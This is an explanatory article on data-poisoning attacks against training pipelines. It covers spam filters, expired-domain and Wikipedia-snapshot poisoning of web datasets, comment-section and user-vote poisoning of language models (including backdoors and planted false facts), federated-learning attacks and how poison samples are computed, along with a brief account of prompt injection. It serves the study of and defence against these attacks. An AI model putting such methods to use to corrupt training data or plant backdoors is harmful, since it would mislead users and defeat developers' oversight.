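# Data poisoning attacks on machine-learning training pipelines

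## What data poisoning is and what an attacker must be able to do

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to make the resulting model misbehave as the attacker intends. To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects examples and an algorithm adjusts the model until it does well on them. The finished model is then used on new inputs. This works as long as the examples resemble those inputs, but an attacker who supplies some of the examples can deliberately make them differ. Each example that the attacker inserts or changes is a poison sample, and the poisoning rate is the share of poison samples in the whole training set.

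The first known data poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Work on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. In their survey, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) object that recent papers often date the study of attacks on machine learning from 2014, when the field was already about a decade old and much of its work had concerned spam.

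### A spam filter from inbox to retraining

Spam filters are a good example because spammers write much of the training data. Suppose a company runs one filter for all its staff and trains it on their reports. The mail server collects a copy of whatever arrives, so anyone who knows an address can add to the training set. Staff label the mail by pressing a button to report spam, and mail that nobody reports counts as legitimate. A filtering step then removes duplicates and damaged messages. A careful company might also ignore accounts that report everything.

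The next step is feature selection, the choice of which input variables the model will use. A simple email filter keeps the words of a message and discards their order. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) shows that such a filter treats the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" as identical to "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" An attacker can therefore influence how the filter classifies the pitch by mailing a harmless sentence made of the same words.

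Training turns word counts into scores. In SpamBayes, a popular filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in 2008, each word $w$ first gets a raw score $P(w)$: the share of training spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the matching share of legitimate mail. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. Since a word seen once or twice is poor evidence, the filter pulls the raw score towards a prior guess $x$:

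$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the word and $s$ sets how stubbornly the filter holds to its guess.

In deployment, SpamBayes combines the scores of the most informative words in a new email into one number, then uses two cut-offs to classify the email as spam, legitimate or "unsure". The vocabulary of both spam and ordinary mail keeps changing, so the company retrains the filter, perhaps weekly, on newly received email. A poison email therefore takes effect only when the next training run counts its words. Barreno and colleagues name this timing as the main limitation for a spammer preparing for a later campaign, because the filter has to retrain on the poison before the campaign starts.

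### Attacks that are not poisoning

Evasion changes an input to a trained model without changing the model. In the "good word" attack on spam filters, for example, the spammer pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail so that it gets through. Poisoning can use the same email. If the filter later trains on it as spam, those words get higher spam scores, and legitimate mail containing them becomes more likely to end up in the spam folder. The two attacks differ in whether the attacker benefits from how the filter classifies that email or from how training on it changes the filter.

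Prompt injection targets language models, which receive instructions and data through the same text input. An attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and a model that reads it while answering a question may follow the command. According to Vassilev and colleagues, indirect prompt injection requires control over a resource that the model takes in while running, whereas data poisoning requires control over training data. The same web page can serve either attack, depending on whether a developer scrapes it for a training set or a deployed system fetches it for a user. Removing the page prevents further injection from it, but doesn't undo what a model has already learned by training on it.

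An attacker can also tamper directly with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of the data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and find it mostly in two places: federated learning, where many participants send model updates to a central server and some send false ones, and the supply chain, where a developer downloads a model that somebody has already corrupted. The distinction between model poisoning and data poisoning is not entirely clear. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, also counts it as poisoning when a customer outsources all of the training to a dishonest contractor. Because the contractor controls the training procedure and the customer never learns which data it used, the contractor can do far more than an attacker who can only send emails, and results from that setting are weak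 evidence about what such an attacker could achieve.

### Names for the attacks

An untargeted attack lowers a model's overall performance, while a targeted attack causes specific errors chosen by the attacker and leaves the model otherwise working normally. A backdoor is a targeted attack that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch on an image or an odd phrase in a text. Backdoors are harder to carry out than other poisoning attacks because somebody must put the trigger into the training data and later into the input. They are also harder to detect because tests on ordinary inputs will not activate them.

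Older papers classify attacks differently. Barreno and colleagues proposed a taxonomy in 2006, and the 2010 version has three axes. The first separates attacks that influence training ("causative") from those that only probe and exploit the finished model ("exploratory"), which is the distinction between poisoning and evasion. All data poisoning is causative, so only the other two axes distinguish one poisoning attack from another. The second separates integrity attacks, which produce false negatives and let hostile inputs through, from availability attacks, which usually produce false positives and make the system block inputs it should admit. The third is whether the attack is targeted at a particular input or indiscriminate. Barreno and colleagues stress that each axis is a spectrum, especially the third.

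Vassilev and colleagues keep the words "integrity" and "availability" but attach them to something else. Their availability poisoning degrades the model on all samples, and targeted and backdoor poisoning both count as integrity violations because they affect a small set. In other words, the terms once described the direction of the error and now mostly describe its breadth. Applied to the spam filter, the two schemes come out like this:

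| What the attacker wants | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks ordinary mail of all kinds | Availability, indiscriminate | Availability poisoning |
| The filter blocks one competitor's bid | Availability, targeted | Targeted poisoning (integrity) |
| The filter admits one planned spam message | Integrity, targeted | Targeted poisoning (integrity) |
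| The filter admits any spam that contains a secret phrase | Integrity, with no separate name | Backdoor poisoning (integrity) |

The second row will confuse readers of both literatures because Nelson and colleagues, who carried out that attack, called it a targeted availability attack, a phrase that makes no sense if "availability" means "untargeted".

A similar problem arises with anomaly detectors, which model normal behaviour and raise an alert when new data departs too far from it. Some of them guard industrial control systems, the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment. Vassilev and colleagues list the poisoning of these detectors under availability, but they describe its purpose as letting real attacks pass unnoticed, which the 2010 definitions would class as integrity. For a detector, asking whether the attacker wants missed attacks or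 false alarms is safer than relying on either label.

Cinà and colleagues, whose framework inspired the NIST classes, avoid some of this by recording the kind of violation separately from the number of samples it affects. They also record whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer or whether any wrong answer is enough.

### Four assumptions behind every attack

Published attacks differ enormously in what they assume the attacker knows and can do, and a success rate means little without those assumptions. Papers most often state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its training procedure and its data. A black-box attacker knows none of these, though some can send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the type of model but not the data. White-box results are useful as a worst case. *Poisoning Attacks against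 Support Vector Machines*, which attacks a classic type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data and describes this as "generally, an unrealistic assumption". It suggests that the attacker could instead gather similar data and compute the poison against that. Cinà and colleagues report that most black-box poisoning works in a similar way, with poison built for a substitute model and then used against the real one. They also consider whether the attacker knows in advance the exact input that the model should get wrong, an assumption that earlier work had not spelled out and that some attacks need in order to succeed.

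The spam experiments show how an attacker's knowledge of the victim changes the attack. Nelson and colleagues observed that adding a word to an attack email does not change the scores of other words, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it. So the best attack email for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail contains every possible word, which in practice means a dictionary. The attacker needs to know only which language the victim writes in and, presumably, that the filter scores words. An attacker who knows roughly what a rival's bid will say can send only the likely words. In one test, the attacker guessed each word of the target email with a probability of one half and sent 100 attack emails into a mailbox of 5,000. The filter then misclassified the target 32% of the time. Vassilev and colleagues describe the 2008 spam attack as white-box,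 meaning that the attacker knows the training data and the model. That description doesn't fit the dictionary attack well, since it requires knowledge of neither.

Whether the attacker can add data or alter existing data gets less attention than it probably deserves. A spammer can send the company new emails but cannot open its archive and rewrite old ones. The honest data therefore stays in the training set, and the poisoned data must outweigh it or target cases where there is little of it. An attacker who can alter data can replace honest examples with false ones, but needs much greater access, such as a password to the archive. Even an attacker who only adds data may not control everything in it. Nelson and colleagues assume the attacker can write any text in the body of an email but cannot choose its headers, the technical lines that record where a message came from, and SpamBayes scores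 words from both.

The errors an attacker can cause depend on how much control they have over labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change labels only, inputs only or both. Changing labels only, known as label flipping, is crude but easy for anyone with access. In the company example, an employee could report the boss's newsletters as spam. An outsider can't set the labels and has to accept the ones others assign. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the staff would always mark the attack emails as spam. Under that restriction, the attacker could make the filter block good mail but had no direct way to make it admit bad mail. To get bad mail admitted, an attacker needs poison that passes as legitimate, like the harmless sentence about watches.

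Researchers call an attack "clean-label" when every poison sample carries a label that a human checker would accept. The dictionary emails arguably qualify, since they are spam. Clean-label attacks suit any pipeline in which outsiders supply the samples and someone else labels them. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware databases, where anyone may submit a file and antivirus programs assign the label. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poison samples than backdoors with false labels.

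The last assumption is how much of the training data the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues remark that it is hard to see how a model could learn anything useful if the attacker wrote all of it. Most published attacks assume a small share, though what counts as small depends on the unit of measurement.

### One per cent, or a hundred emails

In the dictionary experiment, 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most users. One can report this as a poisoning rate of 1% or as 101 emails, and both seem easy to achieve at this scale. The difference matters when the training set is much larger or smaller. Poisoning 1% of a billion documents takes ten million documents, which is far harder than producing 101. But 100 attack emails added to the 500 that a new employee's personal filter has learned from would make up a sixth of the training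 set.

Whether the number of poison examples or their share of the training data matters more depends on the clean data they compete with. In SpamBayes, the share matters more for a common word. Suppose the training data has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 50 of the spam emails and 200 of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is 0.20. Adding 100 poison emails that contain the word, all labelled spam, raises the score to about 0.42. If the mailbox were a hundred times larger with the same proportions, the same 100 emails would leave the score at about 0.20, and an attacker would need 10,000 to get the original effect.

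Suppose instead that the poison contains the name of a competitor's new product, which no other email has mentioned yet. Its raw score is 1 in either mailbox, and the smoothed score depends only on how many poison emails contain it. The million honest emails in the larger mailbox do not help, because none of them says anything about that word. (The rest of the bid still counts towards the verdict, so one tainted name need not sink it.)

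Broader results fit this picture, though they do not prove it for every kind of model. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li about a learner that must keep its overall error below $\varepsilon$ while an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples. In general, the attacker can make the learner fail once $\beta \geq \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For a permitted error of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data, whatever the size of the training set. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features, which need a number of poison samples proportional to the size of that group. An attacker can therefore target a small group in a huge training set by poisoning a fraction of the data that looks negligible. Researchers have since tested directly whether a fixed number of poison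 samples is also enough against language models as their training sets grow.

Even a rate can mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. In one version of the attack, 204 dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages but held about 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail together, so the attacker controlled more than four fifths of the words in the training data. Nelson and colleagues report both figures and argue that the number of messages is more visible, but they grant that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect. A defender who checked the length of emails could easily have noticed these.

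## How poisoned data enters a training pipeline

An attacker can poison a company's spam filter just by emailing the company. It is less obvious how an outsider would get data into the training set of a large image or language model, and most research has skipped the question. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a great many studies assume the attacker can modify the training data and examine the resulting damage. They investigated whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could get the data in, and found two ways to do it.

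### Buying expired domains

Hosting several hundred million images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so many dataset maintainers publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. Whoever controls an address can change the image there after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this "split-view poisoning" because the maintainer and the later user see different images at the same address.

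The simplest way to take over an address is to buy its domain name. Owners rent domain names for limited periods, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name. Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out names that speculators already held.

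In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% were on expired domains. Controlling 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets, according to the paper's text (its table gives slightly lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%). Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. Even new datasets are exposed, because domains can expire during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when it came out in August 2022, the domains hosting 0.1% of its images could already be bought for under $1,000.

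This attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They received about 15 million a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the dataset's images listed on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. For one set of 3.3 million images, this rule reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses to 64. They still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

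The researchers' servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, which download programs skip, so no one received poisoned data. To test the effect on a model, the researchers swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures to text. Since a domain owner can't edit the captions, they looked for existing captions that suited the attack. To make the model recognise an unrelated photo as an apple, they found 1,000 captions containing "apple" on domains for sale and put the photo at each of those addresses. This changed 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack worked for 60% of the ten photos they tried. In another test, they put harmless photos behind captions that the dataset marks as unsafe, and the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged 90% of those photos. They ran all these tests on a single trained model because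 retraining is expensive, so the percentages are based on about twenty cases.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies of its text. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before the revert keeps the vandalised text permanently. An attacker who knows when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call "frontrunning".

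The timing turns out to be predictable. At the time of the study, copying of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at almost the same pace each time, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time. The copying time $t_i$ of article $i$ is therefore roughly

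$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot and the two "prev" terms are the matching times for the previous one. Wikimedia doesn't publish $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, but the edit history shows which edits made it into the previous snapshot and which came too late, and that narrows the time down. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the best estimate that Carlini and colleagues could make afterwards, and that estimate was itself uncertain by about half an hour.

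An edit therefore has to survive for about an hour. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions took longer than that. Carlini and colleagues combine the two distributions, choose the best moment to edit, and conclude that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English, mainly because copying a smaller encyclopedia is quicker and more predictable.

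The 6.5% figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. An attacker would have to vandalise every article to poison 6.5% of them, and Carlini and colleagues concede that editing limits and IP address bans would stop anyone long before that. But an attacker who wants a false sentence in one particular article has that chance on each attempt and can keep trying. The team made no edits, which they thought would be unethical. They inferred the figure from old records, using edit comments containing words such as "revert" to estimate how long edits survived.

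### What maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. The check is optional, partly because it also rejects images that a website has only resized. Publishing hashes only helps if people check them. PubFig and another old face dataset already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

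Only some newer datasets include hashes. Three large ones released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had none. CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion images and captions, still distributes addresses for each user to download from, but its metadata includes an image hash, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

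The paper's peer reviewers objected that the domain attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new weakness. The reply was that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. Both points seem partly right, since the fix was well known but almost nobody was using it.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus for language models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an attacker can't buy or edit most of those pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could use comment sections instead. Anyone can write there, and a script can post in bulk, but the comments must get past the website's moderation and the cleaning that developers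 apply to crawled text.

They sampled 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the existing comments in their copies with short questions and answers of their own and ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3. The program that extracts text from the page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. After that came filters for oddities such as repetition or extreme length, for pages not in English and for poor quality. These passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, which multiplies out to 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is then

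$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. The filters were not reacting to the poison, since pages with their original comments did only slightly better (7.2% instead of 5.5%).

In an earlier experiment, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. But most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skips them needs only about 6,300 postings.

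That probably overstates an attacker's chances. Graf and colleagues counted any page with comments as open, although many sites require a login or delete spam. They posted nothing on real websites and tested the posting step only on their own installation of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with anonymous comments allowed. It is unknown how many of the 6,300 comments would stay up until a crawler arrived.

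Attackers can't poison Common Crawl's data by buying adverts on other people's pages. An advert loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens, so the saved copy contains an empty box where the advert would appear.

### User feedback, threat feeds and hired labellers

Companies that run chat assistants can train them on users' ratings. Anyone with an account and some time can contribute, but the interface restricts what they can write. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, notes that users have to prompt the model before they can rate it. An attacker therefore has to get the model to produce a false statement before giving it a good rating. In the study's survey, 76% of 526 respondents had used the thumbs up or down, and only 29% had written comments.

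*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user can poison a language model by voting on its answers. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the user can prompt it until it gives the desired false answer, then upvote that answer and downvote the alternatives. Training on those votes changed the model for everyone. The researchers used the method to plant invented facts and false financial news and to make the model write less secure code. The company can guard against the attack between collecting votes and training on them, for example by limiting how much one account can contribute. The attack is hard to detect because the user does only what the interface allows.

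VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, runs each upload through many antivirus programs, and developers of malware detectors use the verdicts as training labels. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes how an attacker can take harmless Android apps, add a tiny pattern that antivirus programs associate with malware, and upload them. The antivirus scan, which is supposed to guard against poisoned data, then labels the apps as malicious, and detectors trained on those labels learn the mistake. Altering 0.015% of the training data, or 15 apps in 100,000, was enough to make a detector reject particular harmless apps that the attacker had not altered, which could ruin a competitor.

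When a developer outsources labelling, anyone the contractor hires can usually set labels in the training data but not change the inputs. The developer can catch careless workers by giving the same item to several people or by mixing in items with known answers. A dishonest worker who mislabels only one rare kind of item is more likely to go undetected, particularly if nobody else sees those items.

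Fine-tuning sets, the relatively small collections that developers use to adapt an already trained model, are exposed because a few bad examples make up a larger share of them than of a huge corpus. Publishing a free dataset and hoping that somebody uses it costs almost nothing. On the other hand, a person can actually read 10,000 examples, which nobody can do with a web crawl. (For a detector in an industrial plant, the attacker might instead falsify the sensor readings that it learns from.)

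### Phones in federated learning

Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In each round, the server sends the current model to a small selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change in the weights, and the server averages these changes into the shared model. The server can't inspect the training data because the data never leaves the phones. An attacker only has to put false data on a phone to carry out data poisoning, while model poisoning requires breaking into the phone to send false updates.

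Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that earlier research made both look far too easy. Those studies typically simulated 50 to 100 participants and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, or pay for access to phones that someone else has already infected. The attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who managed all this could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing bank fraud.

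Shejwalkar and colleagues propose that an attacker can realistically compromise at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access. They base these limits on surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, not on a count of infected phones. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. The researchers assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, and they study only untargeted attacks, so their conclusions don't cover backdoors.

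They had no access to a live system and simulated one with public datasets: handwritten characters split among 34,000 participants, small photographs among 1,000 and shopping records among 5,000. These are the accuracies they give in the introduction for a server that simply averages the updates:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
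| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", which is an overstatement given a loss of nine or ten points. Their detailed results for handwriting also differ, with a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and only 2 from model poisoning, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

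The case is much stronger when the server uses a simple defence called norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a fixed size before averaging. No attack then reduced accuracy by more than about one point at the realistic percentages. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with model poisoning from 0.1% of devices, accuracy fell by less than 5%. Limiting how much data each phone can contribute also defended effectively against data poisoning.

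Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to how the server selects phones. In their simulations it picked 25 to 50 per round. With 50, and 0.01% of devices compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone, and the honest updates in between repair the damage. But they note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 phones per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include a compromised one. They found that the number picked makes no noticeable difference except when the attacker sends false updates to a server that uses plain averaging. In that case, one compromised phone can stop the model from learning. Their results therefore give good support for using norm bounding but only weak support for plain averaging without it.

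They also considered federated learning among a few dozen banks or hospitals, where data poisoning by customers or patients had no effect. They didn't test model poisoning, on the grounds that these institutions are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software.

The most direct reply goes after the assumption about fake accounts. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agree that breaking into millions of real phones is unrealistic, but say that an attacker doesn't need to. Free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer. These fake participants have no real user data, but the server sends them the current model $w^t$ in any round for which it selects them. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random weights, and each fake participant returns the update

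$$g^t = \lambda\,(w' - w^t)$$

Each fake participant sends an update that points from the current model to a useless one, multiplied by a large number $\lambda$. Because all the fake participants aim for the same useless model in every round, their updates add up, whereas random noise would largely cancel out.

In simulations with 1,000 genuine participants, adding 10 fake ones reduced a model trained by plain averaging to random guessing. Adding 100 lowered accuracy on the shopping records by 32 points, even though the server discarded the most extreme values before averaging. On a dataset of clothing images, combining that defence with norm bounding reached at most 68% accuracy, compared with 85% without an attack. Cao and Gong also object to the reasoning about rare selection, because security analyses should consider the worst case and a compromised phone picked in one of the last rounds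 can ruin the model with no time left to repair it.

At Gboard's scale, 100 fake participants per 1,000 genuine ones means 100 million fake phones. Cao and Gong show that emulating a phone is cheap, but not that a real operator would let so many in. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an operator would not, and say that one with millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. The disagreement mostly depends on a real system's enrolment checks, which neither paper tests. Later researchers have partly accepted the criticism of unrealistic settings. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

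### Access and effect need separate evidence

The dispute over federated learning is about how many participants an attacker can control. Experiments on what those participants do to the model can't settle it. Likewise, an attacker who can tamper with the training data won't necessarily affect the finished model.

Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments would reach a corpus, then separately tested how poisoned text affects a model. They trained language models on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when the passages made up 0.001% of the training text, and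 71.5% when they made up 0.1%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples, as developers do before releasing an assistant. In the largest model, the shift fell from 19 points to 2.6 at the higher rate and from 11.2 to 2.3 at the lower one. The smallest, a 65-million-parameter model, kept about 40% of the shift at the higher rate. If the trend continues in much larger models, an attacker could get this kind of poison past every filter and still have little influence on the assistant that people use. That is far from certain, because the tested models are tiny by current standards. A preference between two brands may also fade more easily than a backdoor.

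Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, about two thirds of the false claims kept their meaning, but the rewriting removed strings meant to make a model output nonsense. In those cases the attacker's page would enter the training set without the poison.

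## How poison samples are computed

An attacker who can get data into a training set still has to decide what that data should be. Fitting a straight line is a simple example. Suppose a developer has ten data points, all at $(1, 1)$, and fits a line $y = wx$ by least squares, which means choosing the slope $w$ that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The answer is

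$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{10}{10} = 1$$

Now an attacker adds an eleventh point at $(3, -3)$. The top sum falls to $10 - 9 = 1$, the bottom sum rises to $10 + 9 = 19$, and the slope drops from 1 to $1/19$, or about 0.05, which makes the line almost flat.

The poison point has so much effect because its $x$-value is squared in the denominator. A point's leverage in this example is its $x^2$ divided by the sum of $x^2$ over all points, which is $9/19$ for the poison point and $1/19$ for each honest one. A point at $(3, 3)$ has the same leverage as the poison point but leaves the slope at 1 because it lies on the line, so the attacker needs a point that has high leverage and also lies far from the line.

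If the developer rejects values outside the range from -1 to 1, the worst point the attacker can add is $(1, -1)$, and the slope only falls to $9/11$, or about 0.82. The attacker would need nine such points, instead of one, to lower it to $1/19$. Many real inputs have limits like this. For example, a pixel can't be brighter than white. An attack that ignores these limits can look much stronger than it is. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) retested Gradient Cancelling, an attack on image classifiers, and required every poison image to have valid pixel values. The attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point, a smaller drop than its inventors had reported.

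### The general problem

Most models have no formula like the one for the slope, so the attacker has to work out how training will respond to the poison. Researchers write this as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

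The right-hand part is the victim's training. The victim combines the honest data $D_{\text{tr}}$ with the poison $D_p$ and finds the weights $\hat{w}$ that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison that maximises the loss $L$ of those weights on $D_{\text{val}}$, a set of clean examples that the attacker keeps for this purpose. $\Phi$ is the set of poison the attacker can insert, and it reflects any limits on values.

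That version is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker relabels the examples in $D_{\text{val}}$ with the desired wrong answers and minimises the loss on them instead. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) did this with handwritten digits in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, labelling every 8 in the attacker's set as a 3. With less than 4% of the training data poisoned, the classifier's error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while its error rates on the other digits barely changed.

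Computing poison samples is hard because the attacker has to retrain the model to find out how well any candidate works. The attacker's goal also conflicts with training, as Cinà and colleagues point out, since training reduces the same kind of error that the attacker wants to increase. A common simplification is to fix the label of each poison sample in advance and adjust one sample at a time, making several passes over the whole set.

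### Label flipping and other shortcuts

An attacker who can change only labels just has to choose which ones, but choosing well is difficult. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 examples out of 100, and Cinà and colleagues note that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Attackers therefore flip labels at random or follow rules of thumb. Zhao and colleagues describe a method that uses gradients to search for good flips.

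Randomly flipping labels requires no knowledge of the model and almost no computation, but most of the flipped samples have little effect. When Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a simple digit classifier, optimised samples nearly doubled its error at a poisoning rate below 6%, while the same number of random flips increased it much less. Ten random flips among 1,000 training images had no substantial effect on a small deep network.

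Some models are simple enough that an attacker can construct poison samples without a search, as with the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes. This is rarely possible with deep networks, because a change that raises the error on one input may lower it on another.

### Gradients from a fully trained model

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the poison would increase the victim's error fastest. To improve a sample, the attacker trains the model, computes the gradient, moves the sample slightly in that direction, brings it back within the permitted limits if necessary, and repeats. The difficult part is calculating how the trained weights will shift when the sample moves.

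*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how to compute poison samples for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. Only the points on or inside the margin determine where the boundary lies. At the end of training, the weights satisfy a set of equations. These must still hold after the poison sample moves a little, so the attacker can solve them for the change in the weights without retraining.

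The same reasoning works for any model whose training loss is smooth and has a single minimum. At the minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero. Differentiating that condition gives the effect of moving a poison sample $x_c$:

$$\frac{dL}{dx_c} = -\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\right)\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1}\nabla_w L$$

The first factor is how strongly the poison sample pushes on the weights, and the last is how much the attacker's loss depends on each weight. The factor between them is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data resists changes to the weights. For the straight line, the Hessian is the sum of squared $x$-values (up to a constant factor). With the poison at $(3, -3)$, that sum is 19, so moving the poison up by a tiny amount raises the slope by $3/19$ of that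 amount.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. They copied an image, gave it the wrong label and then altered its pixels. In the example runs they show, this single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The average error over many runs kept rising as they added more poison images, though individual runs varied widely. The optimised images also looked odd; a 7 labelled as a 1, for example, gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

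As with the straight line, the boundary mattered, because the error of a linear support vector machine can keep growing as the poison moves further away. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to limit how far it could go. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the poison moved to a corner of the permitted box and stopped.

The attacker needs the training data or a substitute for it, has to know the learning algorithm, and must control the label of the poison. The calculation produces a list of numbers, and the attacker still has to make something real that matches it. This is easy for an image, because the numbers are its pixels, but may be hard for an email, because the filter's processing steps are not easy to reverse. Researchers have since derived similar gradients for other models, including LASSO, which selects features while it trains.

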